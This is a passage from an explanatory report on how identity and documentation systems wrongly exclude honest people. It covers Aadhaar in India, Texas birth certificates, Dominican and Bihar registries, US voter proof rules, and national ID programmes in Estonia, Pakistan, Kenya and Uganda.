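| Jharkhand experiment, fingerprints only | 2.4% | Extra exclusion compared with areas without the machines |
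| Jharkhand experiment, July 2017 | 13% | Extra people who got no ration in the worst month |
| Drèze, 2017 | 10–20% | Failed fingerprint checks in Jharkhand |

Failed checks are the highest figure because many people who fail one still get their grain by trying another finger, sending a daughter or persuading the dealer. Totapally and colleagues found that 3.2 per cent of ration users received their grain despite a failed check, while 1.5 per cent failed the check and did not receive it. About a third of those with a failed check therefore went without.

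The national figure of 0.8 per cent is low partly because it is an average for the whole country, and partly because it covers only services that people had already received, which leaves out anyone who never got onto the list. Totapally and colleagues estimated that 102 million people had no Aadhaar number, 75 million of them children. In Assam, where the government had held back enrolment during a dispute over migration, 90 per cent of people had no number. Nearly a third of homeless people had none.

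The funder of that report, Omidyar Network India, also funds digital identity projects, but the data are public and some of the findings are unfavourable to Aadhaar. Aadhaar also brought people in. For 8 per cent it was their first ID of any kind, and 49 per cent had used it to get a service for the first time. Two-thirds of the people it had shut out of a service still said they were satisfied with Aadhaar.

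At the other extreme, some surveys set out to find the victims. Odisha Khadya Adhikar Abhijan's *Aadhaar Induced Exlusion in Odisha* (2019), by a right-to-food network, covers 348 households in 82 villages that had lost two months' rice because their Aadhaar numbers were not linked. Volunteers visited these families because they had been refused, so the survey is good evidence that the refusals happened but no evidence of how common they were.

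Some official totals are also easy to misread. Drèze (2017), in *Why linking Aadhaar to PDS threatens to disrupt food security*, reports that only 61 per cent of Rajasthan's grain passed through the fingerprint machines in July 2016. Dealers may have stolen the other 39 per cent or handed it to real customers using the old paper register, and nobody could tell which.

### Small faults

Most of the people in these counts had done nothing wrong and had no major problem with their papers. A typical fault is a single character or blank space.

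People who don't know their full birth date are a common example. Registrars in Thailand used to leave the day and month empty when a family didn't know them, and officials in rural Bangladesh often wrote 1 January. Clerks accepted these records for decades. ESCAP's *Filling in the blanks* (2025) describes how modern databases that require a full date now reject people whose date is incomplete when they apply for a bank account, medical care or a passport. Thailand has begun to let registrars assign an assumed date, and Switzerland and Australia allow fictitious ones. An assigned date lets the person complete the form, but their older papers will still have the blank, and a clerk comparing documents to find fraud will notice the difference.

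In the 2019 survey, 4 per cent of Aadhaar holders knew of an error on their card. A wrong date of birth, reported by 2.5 per cent, was five times as common as a wrong name. The earlier IDinsight survey found that 8.8 per cent knew of an error, according to its funder, Omidyar Network. Both surveys rely on people noticing errors, and someone who can't read will not report a misspelling.

Misspellings do most of their harm when a computer compares two databases. Indian names have several accepted spellings in the Latin alphabet, and a ration clerk and an Aadhaar operator may each have chosen a different one. Khera describes Sanni Tuti, whose link failed because of a misspelt name. The risk of a mismatch grows with the number of documents. If each of five papers has a 2 per cent chance of a variant spelling, 9.6 per cent of honest applicants will have at least one mismatch (1 − 0.98⁵). The percentages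 are illustrative, but requiring several matching papers, which would stop a careless forger, creates this risk for honest applicants.

Correcting an error is also hard. A third of the people who tried to update their Aadhaar details found it difficult, and one in five failed.

Fingerprints wear down with age, manual work and illness. The Wire's *Digital Exclusion* describes Sukra Oram, who enrolled but could no longer authenticate after her hands changed. She died at 82 without recovering her benefits. The official fallback for such people is a one-time code sent by phone, but only 39 per cent of holders in the 2019 survey had linked a correct number.

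Andhra Pradesh had a better fallback in an earlier scheme that paid pensions and wages with biometric smart cards. If a scan failed, staff could take the fingerprint on paper, or a trusted local official could vouch for the person. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2022), in *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs*, report that theft fell and recipients were better off. They attribute this more to the state's priorities than to its equipment, because Andhra Pradesh aimed to improve the service, while Jharkhand aimed to save money. However, Khera cites work showing that some 20,000 pensioners in Andhra Pradesh could not collect their money despite a working exemption.

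### Names cancelled in bulk

Cancelling ration cards can shut out many people at once, while a failed scan affects one customer at a time. On 27 March 2017 Jharkhand's most senior civil servant announced that every ration card without an Aadhaar number would become void on 5 April. The state government said nearly 300,000 cards were invalid. At other times that year it gave totals of up to 1.16 million, and it listed the removal of "fake" cards among its achievements.

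Checks in three areas found that most of the cancelled cards belonged to living, eligible people, and the experimenters' survey had the same result. Households with unlinked cards tended to be poorer, less educated and of lower caste than households with linked cards. Nobody had told them that their cards had been cancelled, or why. One of them was the family of Santoshi Kumari, an eleven-year-old who died on 28 September 2017 after prolonged hunger.

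Khera and other activists compiled a list of 42 hunger-related deaths since 2017 that they connect with compulsory Aadhaar. The list comes from campaigners, and the cause of a death in a hungry household is hard to establish, but a cancelled card can do lasting harm. People who had their pensions restored did not receive payments for the months they had missed.

Cancelling records that were not linked by a deadline treats a failure to respond as evidence of fraud. The people least likely to respond include the dead and the invented, but also migrants, the bedridden and those who never heard about the deadline. A list of non-responders is useful for deciding which households to visit, but it is close to useless for identifying fraud until somebody has visited them.

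India's food ministry moved partly in that direction in July 2025. Under its amended rules, states suspend a ration card that has gone unused for six months, then have three months to visit the household and check its identity. This is still a problem for a family that has been away for work, because its food stops before the visit. In November 2025 the ministry said that states had removed about 22.5 million ineligible people in a few months, including dead people, car owners and company directors. As with earlier counts of deleted names, some of those removed may have been eligible.

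Some programmes are replacing fingerprint checks with face recognition. Since July 2025, workers in India's nutrition scheme for young children, pregnant women and new mothers have had to match the recipient's face before handing over take-home rations. Face recognition should help people with worn fingerprints, and in UIDAI's tests it rejected only 0.5 per cent of genuine holders. At that rate, a million monthly collections would still produce 5,000 wrongful rejections, in addition to failures caused by broken phones and poor signal. The Jharkhand experiment used fingerprints, so its results don't show how well face recognition works.

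### Texas midwives

Paper proof can shut out honest people in the same way. In a series of federal cases in the 1990s, several midwives and other birth attendants in the Rio Grande Valley of Texas admitted to registering babies born in Mexico as born in Texas, which produced genuine certificates with false birthplaces.

The same attendants had delivered thousands of babies who really were born in Texas, and nothing on a certificate showed whether the birth was one of these. The State Department, which issues US passports, began to doubt applicants whom a suspect midwife had delivered. It asked them for other evidence of their birth, such as records of the mother's pregnancy, a baptismal certificate or proof of where the family had been living. Forty years later, many had no such evidence, and the department refused them passports. If one in fifty of a midwife's registrations was false, refusing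 everyone on her list would turn away 49 citizens for each false claim it stopped.

The American Civil Liberties Union sued on behalf of such applicants in 2008, and the government settled in 2009 by agreeing to review cases under new procedures. Complaints resumed in 2018, when lawyers in the region described citizens who had lost their passports and, in some cases, been held in immigration detention. The department said that its policy had not changed and that refusals in midwife cases were at a six-year low.

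These families had registered their children on time, with the attendant the law required. Someone else committed the fraud, but the applicants faced the consequences because the registry had kept no second source of evidence.

### The Dominican Republic's registers

Juliana Deguis Pierre was born to Haitian parents in 1984 in the Dominican Republic, where registrars recorded her birth. When she applied for a voter's identity card, officials refused it and kept her birth certificate. On 23 September 2013 the Constitutional Court ruled that she had never been Dominican, because her parents had been "in transit" when she was born. The court ordered the electoral board, which runs the civil registry, to search the registers back to 21 June 1929 for others like her.

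A 2012 government survey counted about 210,000 people born in the Dominican Republic to Haitian immigrants. Not all of them were left without a nationality, and estimates of how many were vary. After protests from abroad, Congress passed Law 169-14 in May 2014. People with a birth entry could have their nationality recognised once the board's audit cleared the entry. The audit produced about 55,000 names in 2015 and later some 61,000. People whose births had never been registered had to enrol as foreigners and could apply for citizenship afterwards. Only 8,755 enrolled before the deadline in early 2015.

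Deguis Pierre's entry was accurate and involved no forgery, but the court changed its view of what it entitled her to. The audit still worked like an anti-fraud sweep, with clerks withholding certificates while they investigated. People without certificates could not easily study, marry or register their own children, so the lack of documents passed to the next generation.

### Voter rolls in India

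In June 2025, the Election Commission of India began rebuilding the voter list in the state of Bihar. People who were not on the 2003 list had to submit one of eleven documents to support their claim, such as a birth certificate, a passport or a school-leaving certificate. Many of Bihar's voters were born when few births were registered. The Supreme Court later made the commission accept Aadhaar as proof of identity.

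| Bihar's voter list, 2025 | Names |
| --- | --- |
| Before the revision, June | 78.9 million |
| Draft, 1 August | 72.4 million |
| Final, 30 September | 74.2 million |

The commission said that the 6.5 million people missing from the draft had died, moved away or enrolled twice, or could not be found. At first it did not publish their names with the reasons. On 14 August the court ordered it to, which gave people who had been wrongly left off a chance to find out. The final list was 1.8 million longer than the draft, but the increase includes first-time voters, so it does not measure how many deletions were mistakes.

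From November 2025 the commission extended the exercise to twelve more states and territories with about 510 million voters. The draft lists left out about 5.8 million names in West Bengal and about 28.9 million in Uttar Pradesh. Both states' old lists included many people who had died or moved, so large cuts were to be expected. The draft totals don't show how many eligible voters the commission left out. The Supreme Court upheld the revision in May 2026.

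The demand for papers may also have created a market for false ones, as police suspect in West Bengal. The new state government has since brought in stricter rules for issuing birth certificates, IANS reported. Those rules will probably make certificates harder to get for fraudsters, but also for citizens whose births were never recorded.

### Proof of citizenship for American voters

Most Americans register to vote by swearing, under threat of prosecution, that they are citizens. On 10 April 2025 the House of Representatives passed the SAVE Act, a bill that would require anyone registering for a federal election to show documents proving citizenship, such as a passport or a birth certificate with photo identification. President Trump had ordered a similar change to the federal registration form in March 2025, and a federal judge permanently blocked that part of the order in October.

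A birth certificate gives the name at birth, so a woman who took her husband's surname would have to prove the marriage as well, and any fault in either record could stop her.

Kansas began requiring documentary proof of citizenship for voter registration in 2013. By the time the courts stopped the rule, the state had suspended or cancelled 31,089 applications because they lacked that proof, about 12 per cent of those submitted. In June 2018, Judge Julie Robinson found that at most 39 noncitizens had got onto the state's rolls in the previous nineteen years, about one for every 800 blocked applications.

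The ratio is imprecise because the two figures cover different periods, some applicants could have completed their registration later, and a few of those blocked may not have been citizens. The 39 also includes only cases that came to light. Still, the rule would have stopped as many noncitizens as citizens only if more than 15,000 of the blocked applicants were noncitizens, and the state presented no evidence at trial of a number close to that. A federal appeals court upheld the ruling against the law in April 2020.

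## National ID programmes compared: Estonia, Pakistan, Kenya and Uganda

A Kansan who could not register to vote could still see a doctor. In Uganda, public health centres have demanded the national ID since 2019, and a Pakistani whose card the authorities block can lose access to a bank account. The harm done by one error therefore depends on how a country has built its ID programme and what it has tied to it. Five questions help to compare Estonia, Pakistan, Kenya and Uganda:

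- What proof gets a person in?
- Do the birth and death registers feed the ID database?
- What happens when a forged paper or a corrupt official succeeds?
- What happens when the technology fails?
- Who has no usable ID, and how many are they?

The evidence is uneven. Pakistani judges and ministers have put detailed findings and figures on record. The fullest account of Uganda comes from rights groups that set out to document harm. Much of what is known about Estonia's worst failure comes from the agency that handled it.

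### Estonia

Estonian hospitals report births electronically, and each baby gets an eleven-digit personal code for life. Registrars enter births, marriages and deaths directly into the national population register. Other agencies check it instead of asking people for certificates, and the law forbids them to build a second database of the same data. Citizens must have an ID card from the age of 15, and the register has usually held their details since birth.

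A forged Estonian birth certificate is almost useless inside Estonia. A forged foreign certificate could still mislead a registrar, and a corrupt official could make a false entry that every other agency would rely on. No case on the scale of Sta. Cruz has come to light, but a false entry in a trusted register would be hard to notice.

The programme's worst failure involved the cards' chips, which hold the secret keys that owners use to log in to services and sign documents. On 30 August 2017, researchers warned the government of a possible flaw in cards issued since October 2014, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip* (2017).

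An RSA key is built from two secret prime numbers, each about 1,024 binary digits long on these cards. Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, by an Estonian firm that worked on the problem, explains that finding such primes is hard for a small chip, so card makers look for ways to speed it up. The method in these Infineon chips produced primes with a pattern. In a scaled-down example, a large prime divided by 210 (2 × 3 × 5 × 7) can leave any of 48 remainders, but the chip's formula would allow only the 12 left by powers of 65,537, so an attacker could rule out three-quarters of the candidates. The real chips used a far larger number than 210 and lost far more randomness. Anyone with a card's public key could have calculated its secret key, at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars in computing time.

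A police official said in the Estonian Information System Authority's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card* that the researchers' published findings did not justify suspending the cards and that updates would start in November as planned. Early that month, however, the authorities suspended the electronic certificates of 760,000 cards. SC Magazine's *Estonia suspends national 760,000 ID cards found prone to encryption vulnerability* reported that owners could not use these cards for online voting, banking or prescriptions, but that the cards were still valid as identity documents.

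About 800,000 Estonian ID cards had the flaw, in a country of 1.3 million people. Engineers wrote software that gave the cards safe keys, and owners could install it from home. By 8 December, about five weeks after the cards were suspended, around 330,000 of them (43 per cent) had new keys, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017). The authority had said in September that it knew of no misuse. The cards were valid for five years, so the last flawed ones expired by late 2022.

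A separate fault took much longer to confirm. The keys for 74,581 cards had been generated outside the chip, so copies could have existed elsewhere. Anyone who stole a copy could in theory have entered online services without the card or its PIN, though nobody has reported such a case. The newspaper Postimees reported that the authority did not accept researcher Arnis Paršovs's claim about the keys without checking it, which took nearly 18 months.

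Few residents of Estonia lack an ID. About 60,000 people there, mostly Russian speakers who settled in the country in Soviet times and their families, are citizens of no country. They are in the register and hold identity documents, but cannot vote in national elections, and a 2025 constitutional amendment also ended their right to vote in local ones.

### Pakistan

Pakistan's National Database and Registration Authority (NADRA) issues a computerised national identity card (CNIC) to citizens aged 18 and over. The card's chip stores the holder's fingerprints and iris scans. NADRA places each applicant in a family tree by linking the application to a father or husband. Children get a separate certificate. To obtain one, a parent must show a birth registration from the union council, the lowest level of local government. That rule took effect in June 2025, according to Aaj News' *NADRA revamps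 national identity card rules to enhance security and modernize system* (2025).

The family tree gives Pakistan a safeguard that Aadhaar lacks. A stranger with forged papers can enrol only by joining a real family, and its members may notice. The safeguard fails if the family or the staff help the stranger. A minister, Talal Chaudhry, told parliament that NADRA employees had put outsiders into family trees and that some families had done so deliberately, according to the Express Tribune. Foreigners then obtained ID cards and used them to get passports.

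In July 2026, federal investigators arrested NADRA officials in Karachi. Unnamed sources told Dunya News that the officials had confessed to processing cards for more than 100 foreigners. According to its report, *Arrested Nadra officials admit processing over 100 fake CNICs for foreigners* (2026), an agent supplied birth, death and marriage certificates and the ID cards of supposed parents, and one official allegedly took 100,000 to 150,000 rupees (roughly 350 to 530 US dollars) a case. No court had tested these claims. If they are true, the forged papers were a formality, as they may have been in Sta. Cruz. According to The Standard's *NADRA Chairman Admits to Staff's Involvement in Issuing Fake CNICs*, the chairman told senators that staff had issued fake cards and that he had suspended 84 officials.

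NADRA's main remedy is to disable suspect cards. The interior minister has given parliament two sets of figures for the past three years, and they do not match. In February 2026, he said that the authorities had impounded 195,110 cards and that 148,694 were still impounded (The News, *Senate told...: 195,110 CNICs impounded in 3 years, 46,416 revoked*, 2026). The other 46,416, which the headline calls "revoked", appear to be cards that people got back. In April, he reported 85,342 cards impounded, 99,680 cancelled and 52,776 cleared, with 48,079 inquiries open (The News, *Over 85,000 CNICs impounded in 3 years*, 2026).

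Neither set shows how many holders were foreigners. The number of cards returned is also a poor measure of mistakes, because courts order cards blocked for other reasons too, such as when a defendant absconds. Khyber Pakhtunkhwa and Balochistan, which border Afghanistan, have about 23 per cent of Pakistan's people but 78 per cent of the cancelled cards. More Afghans live there, and officials scrutinise Pashtun families there more closely, so the figures are consistent with both real fraud and excessive suspicion.

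A blocked card does far more damage than a failed fingerprint scan. Ruling on eleven petitions in 2021, the Islamabad High Court said that a blocked card "virtually brings the life of an affected person to a halt". The person can lose work, bank accounts, schooling and health care, and relatives suffer as well, according to Dawn's *Nadra doesn't have powers to render a citizen stateless* (2021). One petitioner was a former senator. The court found nothing on record to show how NADRA or the intelligence agency had decided that the petitioners were foreigners.

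Five years later, the Sindh High Court in Karachi considered the same practice in *Abubakar Hassan v Federation of Pakistan and Others* (2026). The petitioner said he was born in Karachi in 1992 to Pakistani parents. NADRA had impounded his card on information from the ISI, Pakistan's main intelligence service, which classed his family as "confirmed alien". The judges noted that the state had previously given him ID cards and passports and had never proved fraud. On 21 May 2026 they ordered NADRA to restore and renew his card within two weeks.

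The judges also held that NADRA's founding law lets it cancel, impound or confiscate a card only on solid evidence and after giving the holder notice and a hearing. The law does not provide for "blocking" a card in the meantime. They called NADRA's demand for family papers from before 1978 arbitrary because no statute supports it.

The government was already trying to change the law. In March 2026, a Senate committee approved a bill to let NADRA impound cards provisionally for up to two months, according to Digital Rights Monitor's *New bill to give NADRA powers to block CNICs* (2026). The bill's official explanation mentioned the "absence of explicit statutory cover" for blocking, which supports the judges' reading of the existing law.

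After the May ruling, NADRA still sent notices in June to more than 1,150 people, most of them in Peshawar, giving them two weeks to appear before a board or risk having their cards blocked, according to ARY News' *NADRA to block CNICs of these people* (2026). Someone working abroad could easily miss that deadline. In another case, Aaj News' *PHC halts deportation of man named Quaid-i-Azam over blocked CNIC* reported that a court in Peshawar had halted the deportation of a businessman with a blocked card. His lawyer said NADRA had asked him to bring his uncle before the board even though other relatives had valid cards. The family tree is meant to keep strangers out of the system, but it can also leave a citizen with a blocked card if an uncle is dead or unwilling to help.

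Pakistan's birth and death registers belong to provincial and local governments, and for years they were poorly matched with NADRA's database. In March 2026 NADRA cancelled the cards of about 4.2 million people the local registers listed as dead, in addition to about 3 million cards that families had given up voluntarily. It also began texting the parents of about 14 million children who had a birth registration but no NADRA record, according to Dawn's *Nadra cancels 4.2 million CNICs of deceased individuals* (2026).

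Some of the 4.2 million may be alive. The state news agency, Associated Press of Pakistan, has reported that provincial registration systems lack biometric devices, so a relative can report a false death without a fingerprint check. NADRA promises to restore anyone wrongly listed as dead immediately and for free after a biometric check, and to name the relative who reported the death. In India, Lal Bihari waited 16 or 18 years to have a false record of his death corrected.

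Pakistan's biometric database also creates a risk of data theft. An official inquiry confirmed that thieves took 2.7 million people's records from it, according to Biometric Update's *Investigation confirms theft of 2.7M digital ID records in Pakistan*.

By 2024 Pakistan's ID database held records on 209 million people. *Citizenship* (2025), a research note by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), gives an estimate of 10 million women without an ID card and links this to the requirement to register through a father or husband. It also repeats an estimate that up to 80 per cent of Pakistan's Bengalis have no documents, but that figure deserves less weight because it comes from a magazine-style photo essay. The note puts the Bengali population at around three million and describes officials treating many of them as foreigners, including people whose families lived in Pakistan before 1971.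 Some had their cards blocked after giving Bangla as their mother tongue.

### Kenya

Most Kenyans apply for an ID at 18 with proof of age and their parents' ID numbers. For decades, applicants from certain communities also had to go before a vetting committee of elders and officials, and often had to bring older relatives' papers. Vetting mainly affected Kenyan Somalis, coastal people of Arab descent, and Nubians, whose ancestors came from Sudan as soldiers in the British colonial army. Kenya's human rights commission criticised the practice in 2007.

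Vetting uses local knowledge in place of documents, so a forged school record alone may not get an outsider through. But it leaves the decision to a few people who can be bribed, and even honest applicants may have to bribe them. It also applies to everyone in an ethnic group, however good their papers are. In February 2025 President William Ruto announced an end to the extra vetting in the north-east.

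That announcement did not settle the problem of citizens recorded as refugees. During droughts, some Kenyan Somali families registered at refugee camps to get food, medical care or schooling, and officials took their fingerprints. When the children applied for an ID years later, officials found their fingerprints in the refugee database and refused them. Campaigners estimate that about 40,000 people are in this position. The fingerprint matches were correct but the refugee records were false, so a more accurate scanner would not have helped.

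Courts have shaped Kenya's programme more than any technical failure. In 2019 the government collected the details and biometrics of nearly 38 million people for a new ID number, Huduma Namba. In January 2020 the High Court allowed the scheme to continue only under proper regulations and barred the collection of DNA and GPS coordinates. The judges also accepted that people without identity documents risked exclusion. In October 2021 another judge found the rollout of the cards unlawful because the government had not first assessed the risks to people's data. *Why a ruling on digital ID by Kenya's High Court has global implications* (Bueermann and Fanti, 2022) discusses the privacy and security concerns behind that ruling.

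The successor, Maisha Namba, is a number that a child is meant to receive at birth and keep for life. The programme also includes a chip card and a single population register. If it works as planned, birth and death records will feed the ID database directly, as in Estonia. The High Court halted the programme in late 2023 for the same omission, a missing data protection assessment, according to Biometric Update's *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba*.

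The halt left people without any card, because the government had also stopped printing ordinary IDs. Biometric Update's *Kenyans suffer huge ID card backlog* reported that about 10,000 Kenyans apply for an ID each day. When a judge lifted the order in February 2024, 600,000 applications were waiting, according to Biometric Update's *Maisha Namba issuance to resume as Kenyan High Court lifts injunction*.

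The dispute resumed in July 2024, when the rights group Haki na Sheria told the court that the government had announced mass biometric enrolment. Justice Lawrence Mugambi suspended the programme, reasoning that the harm would be hard to undo if the court later found the scheme unconstitutional, according to Biometric Update's *Kenyan high court pauses national digital ID for third time*. Biometric Update's *Kenya's digital ID delivery back on* reports that he lifted the order on 12 August because a long stoppage would hurt the public. Both decisions make sense, since a biometric database is hard to undo but delay harms people waiting for a first ID. The government was still issuing Maisha cards in 2025.

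### Uganda

Uganda's National Identification and Registration Authority (NIRA) registers births and deaths and also issues IDs. Combining these functions helps less than it might because only about a third of young children had a registered birth in a 2016 survey. When mass enrolment began in 2014, most adults had no birth record, so local committees judged who was a citizen. The constitution ties citizenship by birth largely to a list of indigenous communities, and members of unlisted groups such as the Maragoli have struggled to enrol.

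Uganda has made its ID a condition for an unusual range of services. The Registration of Persons Act of 2015 requires public institutions to ask for the number or the card, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Human rights gateway or gatekeeper*. People previously used voter cards, driving permits or baptismal cards, Global Press Journal reported. A poor woman told its reporter that an official had offered to help with her ID for 5,000 shillings (about $1.40), which she did not have.

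The main field study is *Chased Away and Left to Die* (2021), by New York University's Center for Human Rights and Global Justice and two Ugandan groups, Unwanted Witness and the Initiative for Social and Economic Rights (ISER). Researchers interviewed people about health care and the Senior Citizens' Grant, a small monthly payment to the very old. They found that health workers had sent away women without an ID, including pregnant women, and that older people had lost the grant. They estimated that as many as a third of adults had no ID card.

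The interviews show that refusals happened in several parts of the country. As in the Odisha rice survey, the researchers sought out people with problems, so they could not tell how common refusals were. The finding still matters for policy because the government could, without new equipment, return to the pre-2019 practice of treating patients without requiring one fixed form of ID.

The first cards were valid for ten years, so millions needed renewing at about the same time. NIRA began a mass enrolment and renewal drive in May 2025 and moved its records to MOSIP, a free, open-source ID platform. NIRA renewed or updated 14.3 million records but enrolled only about 6.4 million new people, 37 per cent of its target of 17.2 million, according to ISER's *Centre Human Rights in Uganda's Digital National Identification System* (2026).

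By September 2026, Uganda's register held 36.15 million people, and more than nine million were still missing (Nabakooza, 2026, *NIRA register reaches 36.15 million people*). ISER puts the number missing at ten million. Both counts include children, so they cannot show whether the share of adults without a card has fallen since 2021.

Another 5.4 million people have not collected their printed cards. The Observer's *NIRA stuck with 5.4 million uncollected national IDs* (2026) notes that this could keep them from banking, mobile money and even civil registration, which would pass the problem on to their children. NIRA's director blamed a staff shortage after the temporary programme ended, according to the Parliament of Uganda's *National Identification and Registration Authority (NIRA) seeks thousands of workers*. ISER counts 201 employees who serve the public directly. If each handed out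 100 cards a day and did nothing else, distributing all the cards would take about 270 working days.

In Uganda, errors are expensive to fix. Some corrections cost up to 200,000 shillings (about 57 dollars), which is eight months of the Senior Citizens' Grant at 25,000 shillings a month. A correction that needs a legal deed and a notice in the official gazette can cost close to a million. An old woman whose card wrongly shows her as too young for the grant may therefore be unable to afford the correction she needs to claim it.

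### Where the differences come from

| Question | Estonia | Pakistan | Kenya | Uganda |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proof needed | Birth entry based on a hospital's report | Link to a father or husband, and for children a registered birth | Proof of age and parents' IDs, plus vetting for some communities | Local confirmation of citizenship for most adults at first enrolment |
| Link to birth and death registers | Same register | Separate registers, matched on a large scale in 2026 | Planned under Maisha Namba | Same authority, but many births missing |
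| Successful forgery or corruption | Other agencies would rely on the false entry | NADRA blocks or cancels cards, sometimes without a hearing | Vetting, itself open to bribery, was the main defence | Reports mostly concern officials asking honest applicants for money |
| Failure or interruption | 760,000 cards lost online functions but stayed valid as ID | 2.7 million records stolen | Court halt left 600,000 applications waiting | Wrong details can cost a pension, and corrections are expensive |
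| People without a usable ID | Few, though about 60,000 residents have no citizenship | About 10 million women, and many Bengalis | About 40,000 recorded as refugees, among others | 9–10 million unregistered, 5.4 million with uncollected cards |

Technology explains little of these differences. Estonia had the most serious technical fault, but it caused few people difficulty because the card still worked as physical ID and owners could fix it at home. Biometrics do help in Pakistan when a relative wrongly reports someone dead, because that person can prove in minutes that they are alive. A better scanner would not have helped Abubakar Hassan, whose identity nobody disputed, or the Kenyans in the refugee database.

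Birth registration coverage affects how many people lack an ID. Nearly all Estonian births are registered. Surveys between 2014 and 2018 found that births had been registered for about two-thirds of young children in Kenya, four in ten in Pakistan and a third in Uganda. ID agencies in those three countries have to accept weaker proof from people without a birth record, such as a relative's word or a committee's opinion, or leave them without an ID.

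Law decides who counts as a citizen and what happens to a person without a card. Pakistan's pre-1978 rule, Kenya's vetting and Uganda's list of communities would exclude people even if every birth were on record. Changing the law can also help people sooner than improving registration. If the law allowed it, a Ugandan clinic could treat a patient without an ID tomorrow, whereas a child registered tomorrow will not need an adult's card for years. Courts can order such changes, but officials may continue as before, as the notices NADRA sent in June 2026 show.

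Some national ID cards in Uganda remain uncollected because NIRA has too few staff to hand them over, even though the owners have already proved who they are.
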